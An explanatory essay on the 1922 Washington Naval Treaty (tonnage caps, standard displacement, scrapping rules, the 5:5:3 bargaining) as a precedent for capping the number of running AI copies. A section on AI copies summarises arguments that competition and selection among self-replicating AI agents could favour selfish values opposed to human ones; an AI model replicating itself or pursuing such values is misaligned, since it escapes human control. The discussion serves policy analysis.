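# The Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for caps on AI copies

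## What was the Washington Naval Treaty, and why is it compared with limits on AI copies?

The Washington Naval Treaty, also called the Five-Power Treaty, limited the battle fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy between the two world wars. The five powers signed it on 6 February 1922. It took effect in August 1923 and expired at the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the First World War, describes it as the first naval disarmament treaty to limit in practice the tonnage and quality of the great powers' capital ships and aircraft carriers. Writers on AI governance have recently returned to it because it is a rare case of rivals accepting numerical limits on a technology they thought decisive.

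### Capital ships and what they cost

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, which carried the heaviest guns afloat. Battlecruisers gave up some armour for speed. The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defined capital ships built from then on as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches in calibre.

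Around 1921 most governments judged a country's power by its capital ships, partly because of ideas made popular by the American naval officer Alfred T. Mahan. He published *The Influence of Sea Power Upon History* in 1890, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute credits him with the popular belief that a dominant navy was critical to national power. According to another of the institute's articles, admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens thought battleships had to grow in number and quality, whether to deter a war or to win one. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed using the tonnage of capital ships to compare navies. In his opening speech to the Washington conference, which the Senate printed with the president's in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he said his naval experts had advised that this tonnage could fairly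 "measure the relative strength of navies". He added that smaller craft should be kept in reasonable proportion to the capital ships.

The treaty counted capital ships even though some prominent people already doubted their value. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, believed that the age of the capital ship was over, and the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe wrote of "probably useless battleships".

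The ships were very expensive. Lord Lee, then the civilian head of the British navy, told Parliament in July 1922 that two new battleships would cost £6.5 million each, or about £8 million with their reserves and stores. American newspapers put the price at $40 million. Rockwell and Heffernan's *Professional Notes*, a digest of the naval press, reprinted these figures alongside the £6.7 million that the British navy had set aside the year before for all its armaments, which was roughly the price of one ship. Building was also slow. Leopold Amery, the Admiralty's spokesman in the House of Commons, expected new capital ships to take about three years after the contract was signed, according to Hansard (1921), the record of British parliamentary debates. Few yards could build them. The royal dockyards at Portsmouth and Devonport could not build a 35,000-ton ship without enlarging their slips,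 which would have taken almost two years more.

### The race of 1916–1921

The United States started the naval race during the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and in 1916 Congress authorised a three-year programme centred on ten battleships and six battlecruisers. The programme continued after the war. In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, John H. Maurer, a historian at the Naval War College, attributes this to Wilson's belief that the country had to either join the League of Nations or arm itself for a world of rival great powers, and to the Senate's rejection of the League. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, at first also planned to finish the ships. By November 1921 fifteen were under construction, some more than 80 per cent complete, and the government had spent over $330 million on them.

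Japan answered with a plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921. That was almost a third of government spending, in a year when the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent. The Admiralty's list in Hansard for February 1921 shows six Japanese ships finished or on the way and ten more only "projected". Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the plan, came to think the country could not pay for it.

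Britain had the largest navy in the world in 1918, but most of its ships predated the lessons of the war, especially those of the battle of Jutland in 1916, where three British battlecruisers blew up. In March 1921 a member of Parliament asked how many capital ships reflecting those lessons each power would have if current plans went ahead. The Admiralty replied, according to Hansard, that in 1925 the United States would have 18, Japan 11 and Britain one (the *Hood*).

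In August 1921 the British government asked Parliament for money to build four new capital ships. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Naval Estimates* reports a speech in which Amery insisted that the ships would replace obsolete vessels and were no challenge to anybody. He also pointed to the American and Japanese ships then being built, each more powerful than any that had fought at Jutland. Both statements can be true. The trouble with the race was that each government could describe its own programme as catching up. Hughes made the same point when he told the conference that one programme inevitably leads to another.

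### The conference and its three treaties

Pressure to stop came first from the American Congress. Senator William Borah proposed a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval building, and Congress passed it by a wide margin. Harding sent the invitations, and France and Italy also joined the naval talks. Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal came for parallel talks on the Pacific and East Asia. The organisers left out Germany, whose navy the Treaty of Versailles had already cut down.

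When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, the delegates expected Hughes to give a speech of welcome, but he presented a detailed plan. He proposed that the three main naval powers abandon every capital ship under construction or planned, scrap many older ones and start no more for at least ten years. The plan listed by name the ships each navy would keep. The United States would give up all fifteen of its unfinished ships. Britain would drop its four new ships and dispose of nineteen others. Japan would cancel eight ships for which it had not begun preparations, and scrap seven newer ships and ten old ones.

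The talks achieved much more than the British had hoped. Presenting the navy's budget in March 1922, the government's spokesman admitted that ministers had not imagined the talks could affect even their first four replacement ships (Hansard, 1922).

Twelve weeks of bargaining changed some details. Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, for instance, and the other two navies received extra ships to balance it. But the core of the plan survived, and Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, count 66 capital ships that the three powers agreed to scrap or cancel. Work on the American battleship *Washington*, then 75.9 per cent complete, stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing, according to the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships' *Washington (BB-47)*. The navy later towed the hull to sea and sank it.

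The conference produced three main treaties, and the naval one depended on the other two to calm the politics of the Pacific.

- The Five-Power Treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, with capital-ship shares in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan and smaller allowances for France and Italy. It also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, which helped Japan to accept the lower figure.
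- In the Four-Power Treaty the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to leave one another's Pacific possessions alone and to consult in a crisis. It replaced an alliance between Britain and Japan that had worried Washington, since it might have drawn Britain into a war on Japan's side.
- The Nine-Power Treaty bound all the states present to respect China's territorial integrity and to keep its trade open to every country. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* treats the three together as a "Washington Conference system". None of the signatories had to act if another broke the promise on China.

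The main dates are below. Those after 1923 come largely from *The Washington Naval Treaty* by the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1916 | Congress authorises ten battleships and six battlecruisers |
| 12 November 1921 | The Washington conference opens |
| 6 February 1922 | Five powers sign the naval treaty |
| 17 August 1923 | The treaty comes into force |
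| 1927 | A conference at Geneva fails to agree limits on cruisers and other smaller warships; France and Italy stay away |
| 22 April 1930 | The London Naval Treaty extends limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| 1934 | Japan gives notice that it will leave the system |
| 1935 | Britain makes a separate naval agreement with Germany |
| 1936 | The United States, Britain and France sign a second London treaty without Japan |
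| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty expires |

### Copies of AI systems

An AI copy is one running instance of a trained model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run many instances. Starting another instance takes about as long as loading the file, whereas a second battleship took three years to build, as long as the first. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts about AI systems with experiences of their own, says that whoever builds such a system could have thousands to millions of copies fairly quickly, because training currently takes so much more computing power than running. The same reasoning applies to models without experiences.

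One argument for limiting the number of AI copies comes from evolutionary theory. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an early full statement of it, argues that where many different AI systems compete, those that spread most come to predominate, whatever their values. Developers choose which traits to breed, but competition limits their choice so much that the paper counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. To reject the conclusion, a critic would have to show that AI systems will adapt slowly, or that there will be few different kinds of them and little competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and adds that selection often rewards selfish behaviour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual scenarios of AI catastrophe "astronomically implausible", but still advises against giving AI agents the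 power to replicate, because selection among copies that vary could produce values at odds with human ones.

Selection needs variation, so it cannot act among a million identical copies of one model, although it can still act between models, through people's choices about which ones to run. The evolutionary argument therefore applies more directly to agents that copy and alter themselves than to large numbers of copies. The case for capping the total rests more on the idea that numbers confer power. If two states have equally good models and one runs ten times as many copies, that state has far more labour for research, software or cyberattack. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could themselves have very strong claims to resources and influence.

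In those terms, the problem looks like the one Hughes faced: several rivals, a unit they all consider decisive, and a race each can blame on the others. Some writers on AI have drawn on the treaty, though for limits other than caps on copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for listing by name what each side must scrap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes it in a survey of how treaties end, and describes it as relevant because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist.

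Both works assume a cap on training. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips, partly to check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Running existing models would stay legal, and their draft sets no maximum number of copies. Miotti and Wasil (2023) had earlier drafted a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In their review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues (2025) found that proposals typically set a threshold for training and regulate whatever exceeds it. The closest this literature comes to addressing copies is a disagreement, noted in the same review, over whether to count inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model.

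*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal scheme that would require every replica of an AI agent to be registered at the moment of copying, on the ground that agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide case by case. The scheme would not limit the number of copies. A cap on copies among rival powers would therefore go further than any of these proposals. The international ones are still concepts or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

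## What exactly did the treaty limit, and how was the limit measured?

The treaty set quantitative limits, which capped the total tonnage or number of ships a power could own, and qualitative limits, which capped features of a single ship, such as its size or the calibre of its guns. It applied both kinds to capital ships and aircraft carriers. It applied only qualitative limits to all other warships, so each navy could have as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as its government would pay for.

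The caps take up only a few lines. More than half the pages of the official British print, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), contain lists of ships, rules for destroying them, timetables for replacing them, and definitions. These details are most of what made the caps hard to misread.

### Totals and single ships

Article IV capped the total tonnage of capital ships and Article VII capped that of carriers, both in long tons of 2,240 pounds. Dividing each cap by the tonnage of the largest ordinary ship permitted gives the number of full-sized ships it allowed.

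| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Carriers of 27,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 | 2, with 6,000 tons over |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 | 2, with 6,000 tons over |

For capital ships, the division leaves no remainder in any row, which suggests that the negotiators had numbers of ships in mind when they set the tonnage totals. The 5:5:3 ratio follows from these totals and does not appear in the articles. When the governments deposited their ratifications in August 1923, France's representative declared that the totals did not express the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

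The limits on single ships were the same for all five powers.

| Type of ship | Largest size (tons) | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000, but up to two per power at 33,000 | 8 inches |
| Any other warship | 10,000 | 8 inches |

Sir John Salmond, a judge, represented New Zealand at the conference. In his report to his government, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), he described the limit on capital ships as a very substantial reduction from the newest designs. The limit applied to ships that a power built or acquired from then on, so Britain could keep the *Hood*, which the treaty listed at 41,200 tons.

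Without a size limit, Britain could have put its 525,000 tons into ten ships of 52,500 tons, each far stronger than any 35,000-ton rival, and the race would have moved from numbers to size. The total was needed too, because every navy could otherwise have gone on adding ships, as it could with cruisers, which had a size limit but no total. France and Italy had some freedom to trade size against number, since they reserved the right to divide their 175,000 tons as they pleased, in a few large ships or more small ones. Italy's timetable provided for 45,000 tons of new construction in one year, which was too much for a single ship under the limit, and 25,000 in another. The timetables for the other three powers listed each future ship individually at 35,000 tons.

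The exception for two larger carriers was meant to let a power finish two capital ships as carriers when it would otherwise have had to scrap them. These ships still counted against the total, so building two at 33,000 tons each would have left the United States with 69,000 tons for other carriers. France could not have built two of that size, but one of 33,000 tons and one of 27,000 would have used its allowance exactly. A carrier could mount at most ten guns larger than 6 inches, or eight if the ship exceeded 27,000 tons. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a site on naval history, the drafters wanted to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

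Either size or gun calibre alone could make a new warship a capital ship. A navy that wanted a 12,000-ton cruiser would therefore have had to count it against its capital-ship tonnage, and a small coastal vessel with one 12-inch gun would have counted too. But the treaty defined only ships above 10,000 tons as carriers, so smaller ships built to carry aircraft did not count towards the carrier total. The powers brought small carriers under the rules only in the London treaty of 1930, as its text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

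### A common ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board. Displacement rises when the ship takes on fuel and falls as the fuel burns. Before 1922 navies quoted displacement at different loads, and some used metric tons while others used long tons, so published figures for the same ship could differ widely. In December 1921 The Spectator (1921) listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* at 40,000 tons. Six weeks later the treaty listed it at 33,800 tons.

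A cap in tons was of little use until the five navies measured tons the same way. Their naval experts had agreed on a standard ton by 4 January 1922, according to the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922), a press report from the conference. The treaty called this measure standard displacement, the weight of a ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, including guns, ammunition, food, fresh water for the crew and all the stores it would carry in war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is the spare supply for the boilers.

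The treaty left fuel out of a ship's measured weight because of the American delegates. Naval Gazing explains that the obvious alternative was to weigh every ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and supplies, such as half or two-thirds. The United States objected because its ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than, for instance, Italian ships that stayed in the Mediterranean.

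Suppose the United States and Italy had each built a 10,000-ton cruiser, the American one carrying 2,500 tons of oil and the Italian one 1,000. If fuel had counted toward the limit, the Americans would have had 7,500 tons for the hull, engines, armour and guns, and the Italians 9,000. Because the treaty excluded fuel, both would have had the full 10,000. The American ship would still have been somewhat weaker, since bigger fuel tanks need a bigger hull, but the gap would have been much smaller.

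The choice of unit made a large difference to the figures. In February 1922 American naval designers drew up a plan, which appears in the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2*, for turning a battlecruiser into a carrier. The ship weighed 38,830 tons by the navy's usual measure but 33,000 tons by the treaty's, which was 15 per cent less and exactly at the limit.

Standard displacement excluded fuel, so no working warship ever floated at it, and nobody could read the figure off the ship's waterline. Each power had to calculate the figure for its own ships and report it to the others.

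The treaty also let existing ships keep their old ratings. In 1929 a member of Parliament asked whether the Admiralty would recalculate the tonnage of its pre-war ships, since the new method would considerably reduce every navy's recorded tonnage. According to Hansard (1929), the Admiralty's spokesman replied that the treaty preserved the existing ratings, so the official Navy List showed standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty. The 33,800 tons for *Mutsu* was one of these older ratings. Navypedia, an online reference work on warships, gives the same figure as the normal displacement (the weight with a partial load of fuel) of *Mutsu*'s sister ship *Nagato*.

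The fleet totals of the 1920s combined ships measured in different ways, and only replacing the old ships would have put every navy on the same scale. The definition of the unit remained in use long after the caps had gone. Diplomats repeated it in the naval treaty of 1936, adding a separate version for submarines, and used it again, almost word for word, in a treaty annex printed in 1947.

### From the fleets of 1922 to the ratio

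The drafters listed by name every existing capital ship that each power could keep, instead of relying on tonnage. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others. It was much simpler to determine whether Japan still had the battleship *Settsu* than how much its fleet weighed.

The lists left out two American and two British ships that were still to come and were meant to balance Japan's *Mutsu*. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes how Hughes, Arthur Balfour for Britain and Katō Tomosaburō for Japan settled the matter in private meetings in mid-December 1921. They compared the fleets partly by how many ships in each reflected the lessons of Jutland. Balfour argued that even the *Hood* did not fully qualify, because it was designed before the battle and only altered afterwards. He wanted two ships of a new and larger British design, but Hughes held him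 to 35,000 tons each.

The final agreement allowed the United States to complete two more ships of the *West Virginia* class, after which it had to scrap two old ones. Britain could build two new ships and then had to scrap four. The treaty's timetables also included a running count of each navy's "pre-Jutland" and "post-Jutland" ships, which gave a rough measure of quality in addition to tonnage.

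| Power | Kept at first | After the exchanges | Final allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 500,650 tons | 18 ships, 525,850 tons | 15 ships, 525,000 tons |
| British Empire | 22 ships, 580,450 tons | 20 ships, 558,950 tons | 15 ships, 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 10 ships, 301,320 tons | no change | 9 ships, 315,000 tons |
| France | 10 ships, 221,170 metric tons | no change | 175,000 tons |
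| Italy | 10 ships, 182,800 metric tons | no change | 175,000 tons |

After the exchanges, the American, British and Japanese fleets would have been in a ratio of about 5 to 5.3 to 2.9. Britain would have been 33,950 tons above its cap and the United States 850 tons above, while Japan would have been 13,680 tons below. France's ships came to about 217,700 long tons, also well over its allowance. These excesses did not breach the treaty, because Article IV capped only "replacement tonnage", the ships that would eventually replace the old ones.

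Prints of the treaty differ on the unit of Japan's list. ibiblio's transcription of *Foreign Relations of the United States* labels the lists for Japan, France and Italy "metric tons". The British print and the official New Zealand print at the National Library of New Zealand use that label for France and Italy but only "Tonnage" for Japan. The treaty defined a "ton" without the word "metric" as a long ton.

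The American transcription contains at least one other error. It lists three French ships at 18,900 tons each, which is inconsistent with the French total, while the British figure of 18,890 is consistent with it. Japan's list was almost certainly in long tons. Even if it was in metric tons, the Japanese fleet would have come to about 296,600 long tons, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

The treaty set year-by-year timetables for moving from the old fleets to the final ones. The United States and Britain would each lay down two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933 and so on until 1939. Japan would lay down one a year over the same period, according to the table at ibiblio, an online library. As each new ship entered service, the countries would retire older ones.

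The three navies would have reached 15, 15 and 9 ships in 1936, but their tonnage would not yet have matched the 5:5:3 ratio. The ships that the timetables leave in service that year add up to about 496,000 tons for the United States, 470,000 for Britain and 296,000 for Japan. Britain's total is lower than the American one because many of its remaining ships were old and light. The ratio by weight would not have been exactly 5:5:3 until 1942, when every ship in all three fleets would have been a new one of 35,000 tons.

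The treaty could expire as early as 31 December 1936, six years before the negotiators' plan would be complete. They never tested the plan, because the London treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday by another five years.

### Scrapping, replacing and rebuilding

The drafters set two deadlines for scrapping so that a country could not claim to have scrapped a ship by taking it out of service and leaving it in harbour. The owner had to make each condemned ship "incapable of further warlike service" within six months of the treaty's entry into force, and finish scrapping it within eighteen. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so the deadlines fell in February 1924 and February 1925.

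The treaty contained a checklist for the first stage. The owner had to remove or destroy:

- all guns, with the revolving parts of their turrets, and the machinery that worked them
- the range-finders and other instruments for aiming
- ammunition, mines and torpedoes
- wireless sets and any platforms for aircraft
- either the side armour and the conning tower, the armoured post from which officers steered in battle, or else all the main engines.

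To finish disposing of a ship, its owner could sink it permanently, break it up or turn it into a target. Breaking up had to include the boilers, the armour and the plating of the deck, sides and bottom. A power could keep only one target ship at a time. The treaty made a few exceptions for sentimental or practical reasons. Japan, for instance, could keep the old battleships *Shikishima* and *Asahi* for non-combatant purposes once it had disarmed them.

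The amount of scrapping is a poor guide to how much strength each navy gave up. Salmond counted thirty American ships for scrapping, totalling 845,740 tons, and twenty British ships, totalling over 400,000 tons. But in December 1922 the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain would have 22 capital ships "of fighting value" with the treaty and 23 without it (Hansard, 1922). By the same count, the United States would have 20 with the treaty and 41 without it, and Japan 10 and 23. Many of the British ships on the list were already of little use, while the American list included the newest ships in the world.

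The treaty barred the powers from laying down capital ships until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. This building holiday had exceptions for Britain's two new ships and for France and Italy, which could each lay down 35,000 tons in 1927 and again in 1929. Afterwards, a power could start building a ship's replacement when the ship was seventeen years old and replace it at twenty. It could immediately replace a ship that sank by accident.

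A country could have cheated on replacement by keeping the old ship while the new one sat nearly finished in the yard. The owner normally had to start disabling the old ship by the day its successor was complete. If the successor was late, disabling still had to start within four years of the laying of the new keel.

Navies could also get round the holiday by rebuilding old ships. The treaty allowed this only to defend them against aircraft and submarines, and limited the increase to 3,000 tons per ship. A navy could thicken the deck armour against bombs or add "bulges", hollow compartments along the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. It could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of the main guns. France and Italy had more freedom, and Britain could finish work it had already begun on the *Renown*.

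For an American fleet of eighteen ships, the allowance came to 54,000 tons, well above the 41,200 tons of the *Hood*, the largest ship on the lists. The added tonnage would not have appeared in the totals, because the old ships kept their old ratings. The thicker decks also helped in long-range gun battles, where shells fall steeply, though according to Naval Gazing the delegates probably did not realise this.

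The United States stretched the allowance further. Its designers could not make good carriers out of the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* within 33,000 tons. The navy argued that the extra 3,000 tons applied to them as well, and for most of their careers it listed the ships at 33,000 tons with a note, when the true figure was 36,000. This was at least a generous reading, because the rule did mention carriers but concerned the reconstruction of "existing tonnage", and these two ships had never been finished.

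### Firm rules and open questions

The treaty restricted ways of obtaining a forbidden ship without building it at home. The size limit on capital ships covered any that a power acquired, as well as any built by it, for it or within its territory. A power therefore could not buy an oversized ship abroad, and its shipyards could not build one for a foreign customer. A power at war could not seize a warship that its yards were building for another country. No power could give or sell its warships to another navy. In peacetime, no power could prepare merchant ships to carry guns, beyond strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

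These rules worked well because most of them depended on things people could see and count, such as a named ship, a keel or the bore of a gun. Arguments arose where the text required judgement, as it did for standard displacement. This was measured with the ship "fully manned" and carrying the ammunition and provisions "intended to be carried in war", but the treaty did not specify the amounts.

In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty in detail which weights navies counted in a ship's displacement. According to the replies in Hansard (1931), the Royal Navy allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, its usual number of rounds for each gun, and enough food and water for the ship's intended service. The Admiralty had no reason to suppose that other navies left out any of their war stores, but it did not know how many rounds, how many days' provisions,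 or what weight per man they counted.

The weights involved were small. A thousand men at 320 pounds each weigh 143 tons. A 16-inch shell weighs a little under a ton, so counting twenty fewer rounds for each of nine guns would have saved perhaps 170 tons. Each figure is less than half of one per cent of a 35,000-ton ship. A navy that wanted to gain thousands of tons had to misstate the weight of the ship itself, and no treaty wording could have prevented that.

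A longer quarrel arose because the treaty banned changes to the mounting of the main guns but did not mention their elevation. The American navy wanted to raise the elevation of the guns on its older battleships so that they could fire further. In March 1923 the British ambassador appealed to the State Department against any such change, and in July 1924 a minister told the Commons that Britain had raised the matter with the United States and was doing so with Japan, according to Hansard (1924).

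Hughes set out the American position in a letter to Congress in January 1925. Reuters reported that Britain considered the change a major alteration, which the treaty prohibited, whereas Hughes agreed with Japan that it was minor. Press Association's *Divergent Opinion*, another report of the letter, described his conclusion that the change would not violate the treaty but might unfortunately promote naval competition. Naval Gazing reverses the positions, with the Americans at first believing that the treaty forbade the change and the British disagreeing. The reports from the time are better evidence of the British and American positions in 1923–1925.

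The treaty created no court or commission to settle the point. The powers had agreed to confer if circumstances changed, and to consider technical developments after eight years, but they left disputes over the meaning of a clause to ordinary diplomacy.

Tonnage also didn't capture differences in speed, armour and guns between fleets of equal weight. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, the American and British navies had the same number of capital ships by the early 1930s, after further scrapping under the London treaty, but the American ships carried over 35 per cent more heavy guns. Measured by the weight of shell they could fire, the American advantage was only about 10 per cent. Whether the two fleets were equal depended on the measure, and the negotiators had chosen tons because every navy could be persuaded to accept them.

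## Why did rivals agree to unequal shares?

Japan agreed to a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and Britain agreed to share first place at sea, because ministers in both countries expected to do worse without a treaty. The United States was building more than either could match, so a fixed ratio limited the Americans too. In return, Japan also got a promise from the Americans and British not to build up their bases in the western Pacific.

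### Hughes's offer

Hughes offered to scrap more than he asked any other navy to scrap. The table compares the plan the Senate printed in Harding and Hughes with the tonnage each navy finally gave up. The final figures come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

| Power | New ships in the plan | Older ships in the plan | Tons in the plan | Tons finally given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
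| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 415,000 |

The plan counted a new ship only if its owner had already spent money on it or gathered material for it. It therefore counted four British ships whose keels had not been laid, but not eight ships that Japan had only planned.

The negotiators based each country's share of the tonnage on the approximate strength of its existing fleet, which spared them an argument about what each country needed a navy for. Salmond pointed out that shares based on need would have given Britain the largest navy, while shares based on wealth would have given it to the United States.

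The three powers still had to decide whether unfinished ships counted toward a fleet's existing strength. Their naval officers checked the calculations together in late November. On 5 December, Hughes told the French ambassador that they had found no important difference in the figures but disagreed about ships under construction, according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). Hughes refused to concede the point because the United States was building more tonnage than Britain and Japan combined.

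Japan's relative strength depended on whether unfinished ships were counted. By the figures in Hughes's plan, its whole fleet came to a little over 60 per cent of the American one without them and roughly 55 per cent with them.

### Seventy per cent or sixty

Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Under the final allowances that would have meant 367,500 tons instead of 315,000, a difference of one and a half ships of the largest size allowed. The navy cared so much about this small difference because of a calculation about war in the Pacific.

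Japanese planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and try to defeat Japan by blockading its seaborne trade. The attackers would need a margin of strength because they would be fighting thousands of miles from their dockyards. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for this kind of campaign. The Naval General Staff, which drew up Japan's war plans, concluded from such intelligence that the Americans needed a superiority of at least three to two, as the historian Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

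If Japan's fleet were 70 per cent the size of America's, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, which was just too small. At 60 per cent it would be 1.67 to 1, which was enough. Japan planned to capture the American base on Luzon, in the Philippines, and then destroy the approaching American fleet in one battle, as it had destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905.

Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, said the Americans insisted on 60 per cent and the Japanese on 70 because the two navies' studies had reached the same conclusions. But the three-to-two rule was only a planner's estimate, since no American fleet had ever attempted to cross the Pacific against an enemy.

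He also argued that Japan, as a sovereign country, was entitled to a fleet as large as anyone's, so accepting 70 per cent was already the most it could concede. In July 1921 the navy's committee on arms limitation had also advised that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70 per cent.

The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō (no relation), headed the delegation and ignored the committee's paper. Hara Takashi, the prime minister, had chosen him because he thought no civilian could restrain the navy's demands.

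Both admirals knew that the United States was far richer than Japan, but they drew opposite conclusions. Katō Kanji reasoned that the Americans needed few warships in peacetime because their industry could build more once a war began. Japan could not do the same, he thought, so its only chance was to start with a large fleet and win quickly. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, thought that no fleet would be large enough without the industry to support it, and that Japan's security therefore depended on avoiding war. Katō Kanji had the better case if war was coming soon, because ships already afloat would decide the first battles. Katō Tomosaburō's view made sense only if diplomacy could prevent the war.

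According to Asada, Katō Tomosaburō decided as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had to accept the plan. The Spectator (1921) reported that week that he had publicly accepted it in principle, asked for changes of detail and said that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. In private he still argued for 70 per cent.

He also asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo for their opinion. They considered the 10:7 ratio "absolutely mandatory", but thought the conference had to succeed because a breakdown would start a much fiercer arms race that Japan could not win (quoted in Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons*, 2022). They therefore accepted less than 70 per cent as unavoidable.

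Katō Kanji tried to stop this by ordering a telegraph officer to send his objections to the Naval General Staff without the minister's knowledge. But the minister had already cabled his deputy and won the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the victor of Tsushima. He had overruled his opponents in the navy without persuading them, and they later helped to end the treaty.

### A race that Britain and Japan expected to lose

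The economic historian Adam Tooze, quoted in The National Interest, dates the change in economic power to 1916, when the output of the United States overtook that of the entire British Empire, which had been the world's largest economic unit since the start of the nineteenth century. By 1921 the gap was also visible in shipbuilding. The United States had 618,000 tons of capital ships under construction, while the 172,000 tons of new ships that Britain wanted existed only as designs and contracts.

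In February 1919, Katō Tomosaburō told a committee of the Japanese parliament that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. A fixed ratio would leave Japan with a smaller fleet, but it would also limit how far ahead the Americans could get. According to Costlow, Katō told his colleagues that it would benefit Japan "to keep them tied down" to 10:10:6.

The Admiralty's estimates of December 1922 support him. The Admiralty estimated that without the treaty Japan would have had 56 per cent as many ships of fighting value as the United States. That is less than the treaty's ratio, and Japan would have reached 56 per cent only by finishing a programme it could not afford.

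The naval programme was already straining Japan. The country's balance of payments was worsening, and it was hoping for loans from Wall Street. Katō complained that national wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending and said, "I am at my wit's end." Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister after an assassin killed Hara in November 1921, wanted to spend less on the armed services and more on infrastructure and schools. He later told parliament that the conference had left "a little surplus for the future".

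British leaders found it harder to accept equality. Lloyd George said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas, and Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the navy, vowed to resign rather than surrender supremacy. But in December 1920 Lloyd George told senior colleagues that entering a building race with the United States would be the biggest decision since 1914, and possibly bigger than that one. He feared America's resources and worried that Washington would demand harsher terms for repaying Britain's war debt. Austen Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, had little doubt that the Americans "would outstrip us in the race" (quoted in Maurer and Maurer).

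Britain's gross domestic product then fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, a drop not matched until 2020. Even conservative newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. Lord Rothermere, who owned several of them, attacked "the folly of the big battleship", and Lloyd George offered him the civilian leadership of the navy. When Rothermere refused, the job went to Lord Lee, with instructions to cut spending and, if necessary, to tell the admirals to go to hell.

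The United States could best afford a naval race, but many of its voters and legislators did not want one. Borah's resolution forced Harding to call the conference before he had finished the fleet he wanted. Harding tried to benefit by making an offer that would either satisfy the public or put the blame for a race on other powers. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that he would first talk sweetly to the other powers. If they refused and it came to a race, he said, "then the United States is going to go to it."

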